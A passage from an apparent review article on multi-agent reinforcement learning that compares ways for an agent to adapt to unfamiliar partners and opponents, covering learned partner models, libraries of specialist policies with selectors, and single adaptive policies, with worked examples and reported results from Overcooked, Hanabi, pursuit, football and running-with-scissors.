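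In a competitive game over scarce ingredients, the system won about 75 to 80 percent of the time, while the rival networks won 15 to 20 percent. Across three games, its final estimate of the other player's goal was right in roughly 60 to 80 percent of episodes. In two of the games, most of the correct estimates came within the first five steps.

The method adds no parameters, but it assumes that the other player acts as the ego agent would with the same goal. For example, a cook that always carries onions around the counter has no good explanation for a partner that passes them across. In a third game, where one player had to hold a door open for the other, agents had to learn both roles before they could interpret each other, and the method outperformed other methods by a smaller margin. It also took longer to train than they did. Raileanu and colleagues left playing with new agents to future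 work.

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the limited view. Their method is called LIAM, for Local Information Agent Modelling. A recurrent encoder takes in only what the ego agent has observed and done, and produces an embedding z. During training, a decoder uses z to reconstruct what the other agent observed and did at the same moment. The loss at each step is

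(ô − o)² − log P(a | z)

where o and a are the other agent's observation and action, and ô is the reconstructed observation. The policy receives z along with the ego agent's own observation. After training, the system drops the decoder and no longer needs any data from the other agent.

In one test, each of two agents had to reach the landmark of its own colour but could see only the other agent's colour. The ego agent had to work out its colour from how its partner responded to its messages. In one episode, it estimated blue at step 7 and headed for the blue landmark. After step 10, it changed its estimate to red, which was correct, and changed direction. Over many episodes, LIAM reconstructed both the colour and the partner's actions with more than 90 percent accuracy after ten steps.

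In all three tasks (this colour game, a foraging task and a chase), LIAM's returns were closer to those of an ideal version with full access to the other agent's observations and actions than to those of a recurrent policy with no explicit model. Memory alone could in principle have done as well, but in practice the prediction target helped. What the network has to predict also matters. A classifier trained to identify which of the training policies it was facing did nearly as well as LIAM in the colour game, where the policies were clearly distinct, but fell behind in the other two tasks, where it couldn't tell them apart.

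LIAM's main results don't measure transfer to new agents, because each task used the same ten policies for training and testing. If the other agent's actions don't affect what the ego agent observes, LIAM's embedding can only represent an average over the possible agents. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) extends LIAM to teams in which every agent learns and uses that version as a baseline.

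LIAM's embedding is a single point with no explicit measure of uncertainty. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf et al., 2021) introduced MeLIBA, which conditions the policy on a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the kinds of agent it might be facing. MeLIBA uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each hidden variable. The spread should narrow as evidence accumulates. The decoder learns to predict the other agent's actions from those variables. MeLIBA also separates lasting traits from a variable that can change during the episode, much as the ToMnet separates character from mental state.

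The signalling game from the previous section shows why the spread is useful. Bob should pass while several codes remain possible and guess once he knows which one Alice is using. A policy that received only one code, drawn at random from those still possible, could not tell these two situations apart. LIOM, one of the methods that Zintgraf and colleagues compare with MeLIBA, gives its policy a random sample of this kind.

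A belief can be harder to learn, though. Papoudakis and colleagues tried a variational version of LIAM, and it received less reward in the colour game than the plain version. They attribute this to the loss term that keeps the distribution close to a prior, which seems to have reduced the information in the embeddings.

### Latent strategies and unfamiliar partners

More recent systems also use the learned space of agents to generate training partners. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TALENTS, which starts from recorded games among simulated cooks. A variational autoencoder learns to predict each cook's next actions and represents the cook's strategy as a point in a space of hidden variables, called a latent space. A clustering algorithm then divides this space into regions of similar behaviour.

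TALENTS trains one policy for all the groups, whereas Ni and colleagues train a specialist for each. The policy trains with partners that the decoder generates to imitate each group. It has a short list of numbers for each group that makes some actions more likely and others less. This resembles the design with many specialists on one shared body, except that the part for each group is very small.

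During play, TALENTS keeps a weight for each group. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every partner action, but first raises each decoder's probability for the action to a power η, which controls the speed of learning. It then takes a small fraction of the total weight and divides it equally among the groups. With five groups and a fraction of 5 percent, no group's weight can fall below 1 percent, so the estimate can recover quickly if the partner changes strategy. When the team switched partners halfway through a game, a version without this redistribution failed to adjust and earned less in the second half.

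A longer paper on the same system, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), tests a harder kind of transfer than the ToMnet experiments. The 12 test partners were unseen cooks trained with extra rewards for particular habits. In one condition, the training partners came from the same family. In another, they came from Fictitious Co-Play, which uses ordinary self-play agents saved at several stages of training, so the whole family of test partners was new to the system.

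The paper compares TALENTS with GAMMA, which also trains with generated partners but doesn't sort them into groups, and with a best-response policy, which trains directly with the population. The kitchens were harder than the original ones, with two recipes and time limits on orders, so the scores are not comparable with those in earlier sections.

| Training partners | System | Open | Hallway | Ring | Forced Coordination |
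|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as test partners | TALENTS | 842 | 643 | 648 | 57 |
| | GAMMA | 574 | 513 | 388 | 48 |
| | Best response | 470 | 454 | 640 | 79 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | TALENTS | 710 | 636 | 596 | 34 |
| | GAMMA | 617 | 538 | 395 | 38 |
| | Best response | 427 | 366 | 289 | 56 |

Training with the other family lowered TALENTS's score by 1 percent in Hallway, 8 percent in Ring and 16 percent in Open. The results for Hallway and Open are noisy, with standard errors of 36 to 108 points for TALENTS. The contrast is clearest in Ring, where the best-response policy almost matched TALENTS after training with the right family, but lost more than half its score after training with the other one. In that layout, modelling the partner's strategy mainly helped when the training partners didn't resemble the test partners.

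TALENTS trained without any human data, so playing with people is a more demanding test. In a study with 119 participants and three layouts, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other systems. Participants also rated its teamwork as more fluent and trustworthy than the best-response policy's.

TALENTS does badly in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can complete a dish alone. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, which used different training populations, the best-response policy scored 70 there, GAMMA 41 and TALENTS 28. The team attributes this to many of the generated partners being weak or uncooperative. A cook that depends on such a partner rarely delivers a soup, so it gets little reward to learn from. Training with a wide range of partners can therefore make a cook worse at the basic task.

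TALENTS is also limited to the groups in its training data. If a partner fits none of them, the best it can do is respond as it would to the closest group. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) avoids a fixed set of groups. Its system retrieves relevant recordings of teammates and opponents, and a second network, the hypernetwork, uses them to set the weights of the ego agent's policy. The paper reports better results than earlier methods with unseen teammates and opponents in StarCraft battles, Overcooked and Melting Pot, a collection of mixed-motive games. The hypernetwork still learns from a particular pool of agents, so its training may not cover a new kind of partner either.

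## The case for separate policies and libraries of specialists

Researchers who prefer specialists argue that predicting a partner correctly increases an ego agent's reward only if the prediction changes what the agent does. Even a fairly good prediction may not help, as in Raileanu and colleagues' coin game. A specialist learns the response directly, without making the prediction.

### What an agent can ignore about its partner

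Suppose two cooks each keep a pot supplied with onions. One always walks clockwise around the counter and the other anticlockwise, and both take ten steps per onion. If the kitchen is wide enough that nobody gets in the way, the ego agent should fetch dishes and serve with either one. A network trained to predict the cooks' actions has to learn which way each one walks, but a best response trained with either cook works equally well with the other.

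Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of what a model can leave out. A planner uses a model to compute updates of the form

T v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

Here s is the current state, s′ the next state, r the next reward, γ the discount on later rewards, and v a function that assigns a value to each state. The average is over the actions of the policy that the planner is evaluating. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same updates for all of them. The paper concerns a single agent in an environment, but the definition also applies when the agent has a partner with a fixed policy, because the partner's policy just helps determine the next state.

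The value functions determine which differences between other agents the ego agent can ignore. For example, one cook might reliably add one onion per trip, while another adds two or none with equal probability. If every onion is worth 10 points to the planner, both cooks are worth 10 points per trip on average, so the model can ignore the difference. If the pot needs only one more onion and extras are worthless, the reliable cook is still worth 10 but the erratic one only 5, so the model has to distinguish them.

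Grimm and colleagues also calculate how much freedom a value-equivalent model has. With 100 states and 5 actions, a full description of how actions change the state contains 49,500 free numbers. If the planner considers every action but uses only ten independent value functions, models that produce all the right updates can still differ in up to 45,000 independent ways. Adding policies and value functions reduces this freedom, and once they cover every possibility, only the true model is left. The argument is therefore strongest for an ego agent with one task, since a detail that is irrelevant to making soup may matter in the next task.

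The team trained small models of simple tasks, such as catching a falling ball and balancing a pole. One set of models learned to predict the next state as accurately as possible, and another learned to produce the right updates. Planning with the second set generally produced better policies, especially when the models had little capacity. Ordinary training spreads a model's capacity over everything that happens. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, makes the same criticism of methods that ignore how a planner will use the model.

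This supports training for the task at hand more than it supports keeping a library. A general agent model could also learn only what affects the reward. Grimm and colleagues suggest that MuZero, a program that plans its moves in Go and chess with a learned model, models its environment in roughly this way. Specialists take the idea furthest, since they make no predictions about the partner and a selector recognizes the partner for them.

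### Recognizing a familiar team

Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2017), in *Making Friends on the Fly*, built a system called PLASTIC that reuses what it learned from earlier teammates. One version, PLASTIC-Model, stores a model of each past teammate and plans with it. The other, PLASTIC-Policy, stores a policy for playing with each past team.

The researchers tested PLASTIC-Model in a pursuit game where four predators try to surround a randomly moving prey on a grid whose edges wrap around. For each past team, the system uses 50,000 steps of observations to fit a decision tree that predicts a predator's next move from features such as the positions of the prey and the other predators. When it joins a new team, it keeps a weight for each stored model. To choose a move, it simulates many possible futures, drawing one model for each according to the weights, and concentrates on the moves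 that look most promising.

After each action a that it observes, the system multiplies the weight of model m by

1 − η(1 − P(a | m))

and then rescales the weights to sum to one. P(a | m) is the probability that the model gave to the action, and η is at most 0.5. Bayes' rule would multiply by P(a | m) itself, so one action that a model considered impossible would eliminate that model for good. Under the bounded rule, the same surprise costs the model at most half its weight before rescaling. This is useful when every stored model is somewhat wrong, as it usually will be with a new team.

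The bounded rule also learns more slowly. In the earlier example of the pot-filler and the server, Bayes' rule reached 75 percent confidence after one trip to the onions. The bounded rule takes 3 trips with η at 0.5 and 18 with η at 0.1.

The rule can also favour the wrong model when a teammate acts randomly. If the teammate goes for onions 70 percent of the time, the correct model has an average loss, 1 − P(a | m), of 0.42. A model that always gives onions a probability of 1 has an average loss of only 0.30, so the rule gradually comes to favour it. Barrett and colleagues state that the rule converges to the true model if the library contains it, but this is only safe to assume when the true model gives a probability near 1 to each action the teammate takes.

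PLASTIC-Model still did well in the pursuit task. Its new teammates were predators that students had written for a class assignment at Bar-Ilan University that didn't mention cooperating with strangers. PLASTIC-Model had only four hand-written models in its library, none of them correct, but its team caught the prey an average of 13.4 times in 500 steps. The team averaged 10.0 when a copy of the students' own predator replaced PLASTIC-Model.

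In another test, the library held learned models of 28 student teams and the system joined a 29th. It did better than the students' own predator, but not as well as when the library included a model of the current team. It also did better than the students' predators in 12 teams from a different class. The system caught the prey more often when it also had an extra model, fitted to 100 observed steps of the new teammates combined with its old recordings, than with the old models alone.

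Barrett and colleagues stored policies instead for simulated football, where a few attackers try to score against defenders in one half of the pitch. The pursuit game has about 10 trillion states, but moves nearly always have the expected result, so a planner can simulate them reliably. In football, positions are continuous, actions have noisy results, and players act every 100 milliseconds. A planner would have to consider far more possible futures and might choose moves that work in its simulation but fail in the actual game. PLASTIC-Policy therefore learned a policy for each team from 100,000 recorded episodes.

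Storing policies makes mixed teams harder to handle. With seven types of player and three teammates, there are 84 possible line-ups. PLASTIC-Policy might need a separate policy for each line-up, while PLASTIC-Model could cover them all with seven models. If a teammate's behaviour changes, the planner can use an updated model straight away, but a stored policy needs new training.

The football tests used seven teams, six of them from the 2013 RoboCup competition. PLASTIC-Policy compares the way play develops to similar moments in its recordings of each team, uses the bounded rule to update each team's weight, and follows the policy for the most likely team. With one teammate and two defenders, the correct team had the highest weight 90 percent of the time after five games, and the agent soon scored as often as one told which team it had joined.

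A single policy trained on the pooled data scored in 38.2 percent of games. A simpler selector, which tried the stored policies and tracked only how often each one scored, needed about 1,750 games to match the pooled policy and about 10,000 to level off at 41.8 percent. This shows how much faster the system learns from watching its teammates move than from results alone. Still, choosing the right specialist adds only about one goal in 28 games. The pooled policy also acted only on the current state of play, so the comparison doesn't show how a policy with memory would have done.

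Every football test used one of the seven teams that the library already covered, so the results show that the selector can recognize a known team quickly, but not that the library helps with an unfamiliar one. Neves and Sardinha (2022), in *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates*, point out that PLASTIC-Policy is effective only when the new team resembles one in the library. To address this, they copy the closest specialist's network weights and continue training with the new team. They report good play from the start in two-against-two football, but the method requires weight updates during deployment. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, raise a similar objection to another method that matches new partners to training identities.

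### Testing and blending specialists

If the ego agent can't observe its partner closely, it must learn from the outcome of each episode. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2016) does this more efficiently than simple trial and error. Before deployment, the designers run every stored policy on every known type of task and record the range of results. After each episode in deployment, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the current type from the result or any other signal the designers recorded. Later researchers applied the method to opponents, including ones that switch strategies.

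Suppose a library has a specialist for each of three cooks, plus a cautious policy that delivers three soups with the first cook, five with the second and seven with the third. One episode with the cautious policy identifies the cook, even though that policy may not be the best response to any of them. A selector that learned about each policy only by playing it might have to try all three specialists. Bayesian Policy Reuse therefore weighs a policy's expected reward against the chance of finding a better policy. The drawback is that preparing the library takes many runs, because twenty policies and twenty types make 400 combinations, and each must be run many times when results are noisy.

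A selector that always follows the most likely specialist can also overlook a good compromise. Take an invented game in which the opponent is either A or B and the ego agent has three possible moves:

| Move | Value against A | Value against B | Average if A is 60 percent likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 10 | −6 | 3.6 |
| Defend | 0 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Hold | 6 | 5 | 5.6 |

The specialist for A would attack and the specialist for B would defend, but the best move under uncertainty is to hold. Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, use this kind of average in a method called Q-Mixing. Each specialist learns Q(o, a), the total reward it expects if it takes action a after observation o and plays well from then on. Q-Mixing combines them as

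Q(o, a) = Σ P(j | o) × Q_j(o, a)

where P(j | o) is the current belief that the opponent is number j. If the mixture of opponents changes, only the weights change and the specialists need no more training.

The average is exact for a game with a single decision. In longer games it is an approximation, because each Q_j is the value of playing on as if the ego agent knew it was facing opponent j. The method therefore gives no value to finding out who the opponent is. Suppose Bob, in the signalling game from earlier, learned the true number only after making a guess. Each Q_j counts him as scoring in all the later rounds whatever he does now, so Q-Mixing compares only the immediate rewards, −0.5 for guessing and 0 for passing. Bob would pass every time, learn nothing and finish with 0. If he always guessed and remembered the answers, his expected total would be about 12.2.

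Smith and colleagues first tested Q-Mixing in a small football game with five known opponents. Q-Mixing and a single policy trained against an even mixture of the opponents each used a total of 300,000 simulation steps. Across 860 different mixtures, Q-Mixing did slightly better, but its results varied somewhat more. In the second test, Gathering, two players harvest apples that grow back more slowly when few are left. Q-Mixing again did better than a policy trained directly on the mixture, which the team attributes to the specialists' stronger play. Against one opponent, the specialist earned 228 and the mixture policy 208, but with only five training runs, the 95 percent intervals for those two figures overlap.

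Adding a classifier that estimates the opponent from the current observation improved the average further in Gathering, but it also made the results much more variable, because misidentifying the opponent led to poor actions. All tests used mixtures of opponents that the specialists had trained against, so they don't measure play against new ones.

Storage and computation for Q-Mixing grow in proportion to the number of opponents. Smith and colleagues reduced both by training a single network, the size of one specialist, to imitate the specialists' combined values for a fixed mixture of opponents. It performed about as well as the full set of specialists, with slightly more variation. A designer can therefore use specialists to train one policy and then discard them.

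*Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement and Difference Rewards* (Nigam, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) also uses every stored policy instead of selecting one. Generalized policy improvement estimates the value of each action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest estimate.

### Fixed policies that avoid conventions

Sometimes a single fixed policy is enough, without a library or a model of the particular partner, as in the lever game from the first section. Partners fail there because each has settled on one of nine levers that differ only in name. Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues proposed for such games, changes the training objective so that the learner plays with a copy of itself whose labels are randomly shuffled in ways that leave the game unchanged.

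In the lever game, if a learner always chooses the same one-point lever, shuffling moves its partner's choice to a random one of the nine one-point levers. The two match a ninth of the time and earn 0.11 points on average. Shuffling can't move the 0.9-point lever because no other lever is equivalent to it, so choosing it earns 0.9 points every time. Training therefore settles on the 0.9-point lever, which a sensible stranger would also choose.

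Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only a limited number of hints. Two-player agents trained by ordinary self-play scored about 24 out of 25 with copies of themselves, but only about 2.5 with agents from other training runs. They had developed private codes, such as using a hint about one colour to mean "discard this card". Other-Play shuffled the five interchangeable colours during training, which raised the score with agents from other runs to about 15. Adding a training task about the player's own hidden cards raised it to about 22.

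Other-Play can only remove conventions that depend on relabelling, and it requires designers to identify the symmetries in advance. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) deals with conventions more directly by training the learner to interpret its partner's past actions as if they came from a fixed baseline policy, such as random play, while assuming that both players will play well from now on. A random player's hint that a card is red is evidence only that the card is red, so the players have no basis for a private code. Designers can then repeat the training with the new policy as the baseline, which lets agents infer more from each other's actions in a predictable way.

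After one round of this training, agents scored about 21 in Hanabi, both with copies of themselves and with agents from other runs. After four rounds, both scores were about 24. That left little room for improvement in two-player Hanabi between agents trained in the same way, and researchers have since turned to human partners. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tests Hanabi agents with artificial players that imitate a large collection of human games, and gives entrants only about 3,000 of those games to learn from.

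These methods need no interaction to adapt to a new partner, but they assume that the partner's designers solved the problem in the same way. Human Hanabi players have conventions of their own, which an agent can't learn by avoiding conventions. Off-Belief Learning also makes an assumption about how others behave, and it uses the same one for everybody.

### When the other agent is also predicting

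Prediction is also limited when the other agent is trying to predict the ego agent. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who can predict the other's next move wins every round, so a player who expects to be predicted will change its move. The only stable forecast is that each player shows heads half the time.

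Foster and Young showed in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that this forecast also fails if the players' payoffs are slightly uncertain. Suppose one player privately gets an extra hundredth of a point for showing heads. If that player expects the opponent to choose heads and tails equally often, heads is strictly better, so a perfectly rational player shows heads every time. The opponent's forecast of 50 percent is badly wrong. If the opponent notices the pattern and exploits it, the first player has a reason to change, and the new forecast fails as well.

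Their theorem covers repeated games of this kind in which each player's payoffs include small random changes that only that player knows. The players always choose what is best given their forecasts, and they learn only from the actions they observe. Under these conditions, no learning rule lets perfectly rational players predict each other's behaviour even approximately, and their forecasts remain substantially wrong for some positive fraction of the time.

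Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, found a related conflict without relying on uncertain payoffs. Each player in an endlessly repeated game starts with a belief about which strategies the other might use. It would be reasonable to want three properties of such beliefs:

- Players learn to forecast the course of play whenever both use strategies that the other considered possible.
- The set of strategies they consider possible is rich and varied.
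- Each player's best response is among the strategies that the other considered possible.

Nachbar proved that for a large class of games, no beliefs have all three. Suppose, for example, that both players consider only strategies up to some level of complexity. The best response to an opponent who might use any of these strategies can be more complex than all of them. Each player is then unprepared for what a rational opponent would do.

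An earlier paper, *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993), gives a condition that is enough to avoid the problem. It studies players who know their own payoffs and choose the best response to their beliefs. If each player's initial belief gives some probability to the strategy the other is really using, a condition game theorists call a "grain of truth", their forecasts eventually become accurate. Play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Nachbar's theorem shows that the grain of truth condition is hard to satisfy for a rich set of strategies.

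*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a set of strategies that satisfies the grain of truth condition. The set contains every strategy that a computer program can carry out, as well as the best responses to beliefs about the set itself. Its members can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. The oracle answers at random when a definite answer would contradict itself. The paper also shows that agents in unknown environments can approach equilibrium if they repeatedly draw one hypothesis from their beliefs and act on it for a while. A computer can in principle approximate these agents as closely as desired, but the paper only proves that such a set exists and doesn't provide a practical method.

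A system that has to complete a task may not need accurate forecasts. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2016) gives a condition under which an agent can do its job even if every type on its list is wrong. Roughly, the agent loses nothing if the imagined and real situations match in every respect that affects completing the task, with their states corresponding so that the probabilities of moving between them are the same. The clockwise and anticlockwise cooks satisfy this condition, so the ego agent could mistake one for the other indefinitely and still complete as many soups.

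The impossibility results therefore support libraries less than they first appear to, because a library with a selector is also a list of hypotheses about the other agent, and a rational opponent can fall outside it just as easily. In matching pennies, the safe choice is to toss a coin, which guarantees an average of zero against any opponent, even a weak one that could be exploited. The theorems also matter less for teammates like the student predators and football programs, which react to the ego agent's moves but don't learn to predict it. A new teammate may still be unlike any in the library, and weights that sum to one can't reveal this. Albrecht and colleagues propose a statistical test in which the agent checks during play whether the observed actions could plausibly have come from the type it believes in. This gives it a reason to stop relying on its library when none of the stored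 types fits.

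## The case for one policy that adapts from the history of play

The third design has neither a selector nor a separate model of other agents, so it depends on what training produces. If knowing the partner's type would raise the reward, a single network with memory should learn to infer it from the history of play.

### Why reward alone can produce inference

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain this through the way training generates its data. Before each episode, a simulator draws a hidden type θ at random, and the network sees only the behaviour that this type produces. Now take all the training episodes that begin with the same history. A type that often produces this history will be common among them, and a type that seldom does will be rare, in exactly the proportions that Bayes' rule gives. A network that predicts the next observation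 as well as possible across these episodes therefore outputs

P(x | h) = Σ P(θ | h) × P(x | θ, h)

where h is the history, x is the next observation, P(θ | h) is the Bayesian belief about the type, and the sum runs over all types. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule or label the types.

The same thing happens when the network learns from reward. Suppose, as before, that a pot-filler heads for the onions on 90 percent of its trips and a server does so on 30 percent. In each round the ego agent chooses a job and then sees where its partner goes. It earns 10 points for doing the job its partner leaves free, nothing for duplicating its partner's job, and 6 points for doing a bit of both, whichever partner it has. The table covers 1,000 training episodes, half of them with each partner.

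| Partner's trips so far | Episodes with a pot-filler | Episodes with a server | Best choice | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | A bit of both | 6 |
| Onions | 450 | 150 | Serve | 7.5 |
| Dishes | 50 | 350 | Fill pots | 8.75 |
| Onions twice | 405 | 45 | Serve | 9 |
| One of each, in either order | 90 | 210 | Fill pots | 7 |
| Dishes twice | 5 | 245 | Fill pots | 9.8 |

After one trip to the onions, serving earns the most on average, because 450 of the 600 episodes with that history include a pot-filler. Training on reward therefore favours the same choice that an agent would make if it put the probability of a pot-filler at 75 percent. Over all 1,000 episodes, the best policy with memory averages 6 points in the first round, 8 in the second and 8.6 in the third. A policy without memory averages 6 in every round, and one that knows the other agent's type earns 10.

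The order of the trips makes no difference here, so the network only has to keep two counts. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, because it keeps everything in the history that helps predict the future. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 short sequences of tosses, each from a coin with its own unknown bias. The network's memory states formed almost the same grid as a diagram of the counts of heads and tails.

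Training on the total reward of an episode can also teach a policy to give up some immediate reward to gain information, which Q-Mixing never does. In the version of the signalling game where Bob sees the true number only after guessing, such a policy can learn to guess early, because seeing the true numbers helps it in later rounds.

Imitating specialists produces a different policy. In another training method that Ortega and colleagues describe, the network learns to predict what an expert who knows the type would do. It then chooses each action with the probability it predicts for the expert, which is called Thompson sampling. After one trip to the onions, it would serve 75 percent of the time and fill pots 25 percent, averaging 6.25 points instead of 7.5. It would never choose to do some of both, since no expert does. The policy that maximizes reward is better, but Ortega and colleagues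 note that it is much harder to learn.

### How close trained networks come

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 14 small tasks for which they could compute the best possible behaviour. In ten, a network predicted the next observation from a source with unknown settings, such as a biased coin. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, so it had to decide when to stop trying the worse-looking one. Each episode lasted 20 steps.

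After training, the networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the optimal agent in all 14 tasks. Their internal states also largely corresponded to that agent's. The match was weaker in one direction, probably because the networks kept details that the optimal agent discards, such as the order of heads and tails.

These tasks were tiny, and none of them involved another agent. The result also holds only if the network can represent the best policy and training finds it. Both conditions become harder to meet as histories get longer. If a partner has six possible moves, there are about 3.7 quadrillion possible sequences of 20 moves. If only the number of times each move was played matters, the network has to tell apart just 53,130 cases, but if the order matters as well, it may have to tell apart far more. Ortega and colleagues also point out that an adaptive policy needs little data once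 deployed but can require a great deal of training. Training can also miss a good adaptive solution, as it did when Ni and colleagues' single policy learned to play statically in the signalling game.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives the same account of transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer can adapt to its input sequence while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. If its training covers a range of hidden tasks and converges fully, it makes Bayes-optimal predictions for that range.

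The mix of training partners also determines how the policy responds to a new one. If 90 percent of the training cooks were pot-fillers and a new partner went to the dishes once, the chance that the partner was a pot-filler would still be 56 percent, and the best policy would do a bit of both jobs. With an even mixture, that chance would be 12.5 percent and the policy would already be filling pots. The theory gives no guarantee for a partner unlike any in training. Much of the work on adaptive policies has therefore gone into choosing the training partners.

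### Fictitious Co-Play

The standard method is Fictitious Co-Play, from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. In the first stage, the team trained 32 cooks separately by self-play, changing only the random seed. Cooks from different seeds settle on different conventions, such as which side to pass each other on. The team saved each cook before training, when it had reached half its final reward, and at the end. This produced 96 partners with a range of skill without extra training.

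In the second stage, a new network with memory learned the best response to the whole pool of partners. The partners' weights stayed fixed, so the network had to adjust to them.

Training with the saved beginners made a large difference. When the learner trained only with the finished cooks, the number of soups per episode fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a model of human play, from 11.2 to 6.9 with unseen self-play cooks, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with partners that had not trained at all. Varying the partners' network designs made up part of the loss, but added nothing when the beginners were already in the pool. These tests changed the partners but not the learner's memory, so they show that varied training helps, but not how much of the benefit came from inference about the partner.

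In a 2021 study, 114 people recruited online each played in this kitchen with agents from every training method. Fictitious Co-Play scored significantly higher with them than both self-play and a population of agents that trained together. It also beat the previous best method, which trains a cook with a model of human play, and participants strongly preferred it as a partner. Fictitious Co-Play needed no recordings of humans for training.

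Later work found gaps in the pool of training partners. Agents trained by self-play learn whatever earns the most reward, so in a kitchen where onion soup is quickest, they all make onion soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who prefers to cook with tomatoes, and a Fictitious Co-Play agent that spoils the soup because none of its training partners made tomato soup. Adding more seeds would not fix this, because self-play does not produce partners with preferences that lower their reward.

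*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) produces varied partners by training new ones to score badly with the existing ones, while discouraging them from sabotaging the game. In its Overcooked study with people, the resulting agent was the only one to score higher than an expert human partner did, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.045). *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) instead trains a generative model of partners, as TALENTS does, and can fit it to simulated cooks, recordings of human play, or both.

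### One network in place of a growing library

In competitive games, designers often build a library of strategies. One method, Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), trains each new policy against a mixture of the earlier ones, then adds it to the library. A practical variant for the video game StarCraft accumulated nearly a thousand agents. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022), in *NeuPL*, identify two problems. Each new policy has to relearn basic skills against opponents that keep getting stronger. Designers also have trouble telling a finished policy from one that is temporarily stuck, so they often stop training too early and fill the library with weak responses.

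NeuPL, short for Neural Population Learning, replaces the library with a single network,

Π(a | h, σ)

which gives the probability of action a after history h. The extra input σ lists the proportions of a mixture of opponents, and the network learns to play the best response to that mixture. For example, if σ describes an opponent that always plays rock, the network should play paper. The opponents are the same network with other values of σ. All the policies therefore share the parts that process observations and remember the episode, and they all keep improving together.

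The main test bed was running-with-scissors, in which two players move around a grid and collect rocks, papers and scissors. Each player sees only a four-by-four patch in front of it. When one player tags the other, or after 500 steps, they compare collections under the rules of rock-paper-scissors. A player can get clues about its opponent, for instance from which objects are missing.

The team measured transfer between policies by training new learners against fixed mixtures of the first two, four or seven policies in a finished population. Some learners started from random parameters, while others reused the observation and memory parts of the network from earlier stages of the same training run. Both groups learned to beat the two simplest policies, but the learners with random parameters took longer. Against four or seven policies, only the learners with transferred parts found a winning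 response, even though the others also trained for a long time. Skills learned against weak opponents therefore made strong ones easier to beat. However, the transferred parts and the opponents came from the same run, so the test provides little evidence about opponents from elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues also compared eight NeuPL policies with eight from PSRO. The best mixture of NeuPL policies beat every mixture of PSRO policies, even when PSRO had used twice as many training updates. PSRO still did worse when each new policy started from the previous one's parameters, which suggests that NeuPL's advantage came from training the policies together.

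The number of distinct policies also levelled off at about 12 when the designers allowed more, because the method adds a new objective only when there is a new strategy worth exploiting. *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2024) extends the approach to games in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. The extended method trains each best response against fixed co-players, reusing what the shared network has learned, and trains the shared network to imitate that response.

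### Responding to any mixture of opponents

NeuPL learns responses to only a few mixtures, and it has to be given the right σ. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (Liu, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) adds training episodes with randomly drawn mixtures, so that σ works as a prior. A player who expects mostly rock collectors can enter that expectation, and a player who knows nothing about its opponent can enter equal proportions and learn about the opponent from play. The paper calls these the informed and the uninformed policy.

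The team first used goofspiel, a bidding game. Each player has five cards and bids one of them for each of five prizes, and sees who won each prize but not the other player's bid. The game is small enough for the team to compute the exact best response to any mixture of opponents. The informed policy came close to that best response. The uninformed policy did markedly worse when the true mixture was weighted towards a few opponents, and the gap narrowed as the mixtures became more even.

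A small additional network, which had no effect on play, learned to estimate the opponent's identity from the policy's memory. Its estimates stayed close to the exact Bayesian ones. Without any prior information, they took a few turns to get close. The policy had learned from reward alone to keep the information it needed, although the additional network may have done some of the inference.

In running-with-scissors, the uninformed policy did much better than drawing one of the eight learned policies at random before each episode and keeping it throughout, even when the draw followed the Nash equilibrium for the eight policies. In goofspiel, the equilibrium mixture did about as well as the uninformed policy. The results differ because a player in running-with-scissors can watch its opponent for a while before committing itself, whereas a goofspiel player uses up a card with every bid, even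 while it is still learning about its opponent. With the equilibrium mixture, the policy is chosen without observing the opponent, so the mixture is closer to a library without a selector than to one with a good selector.

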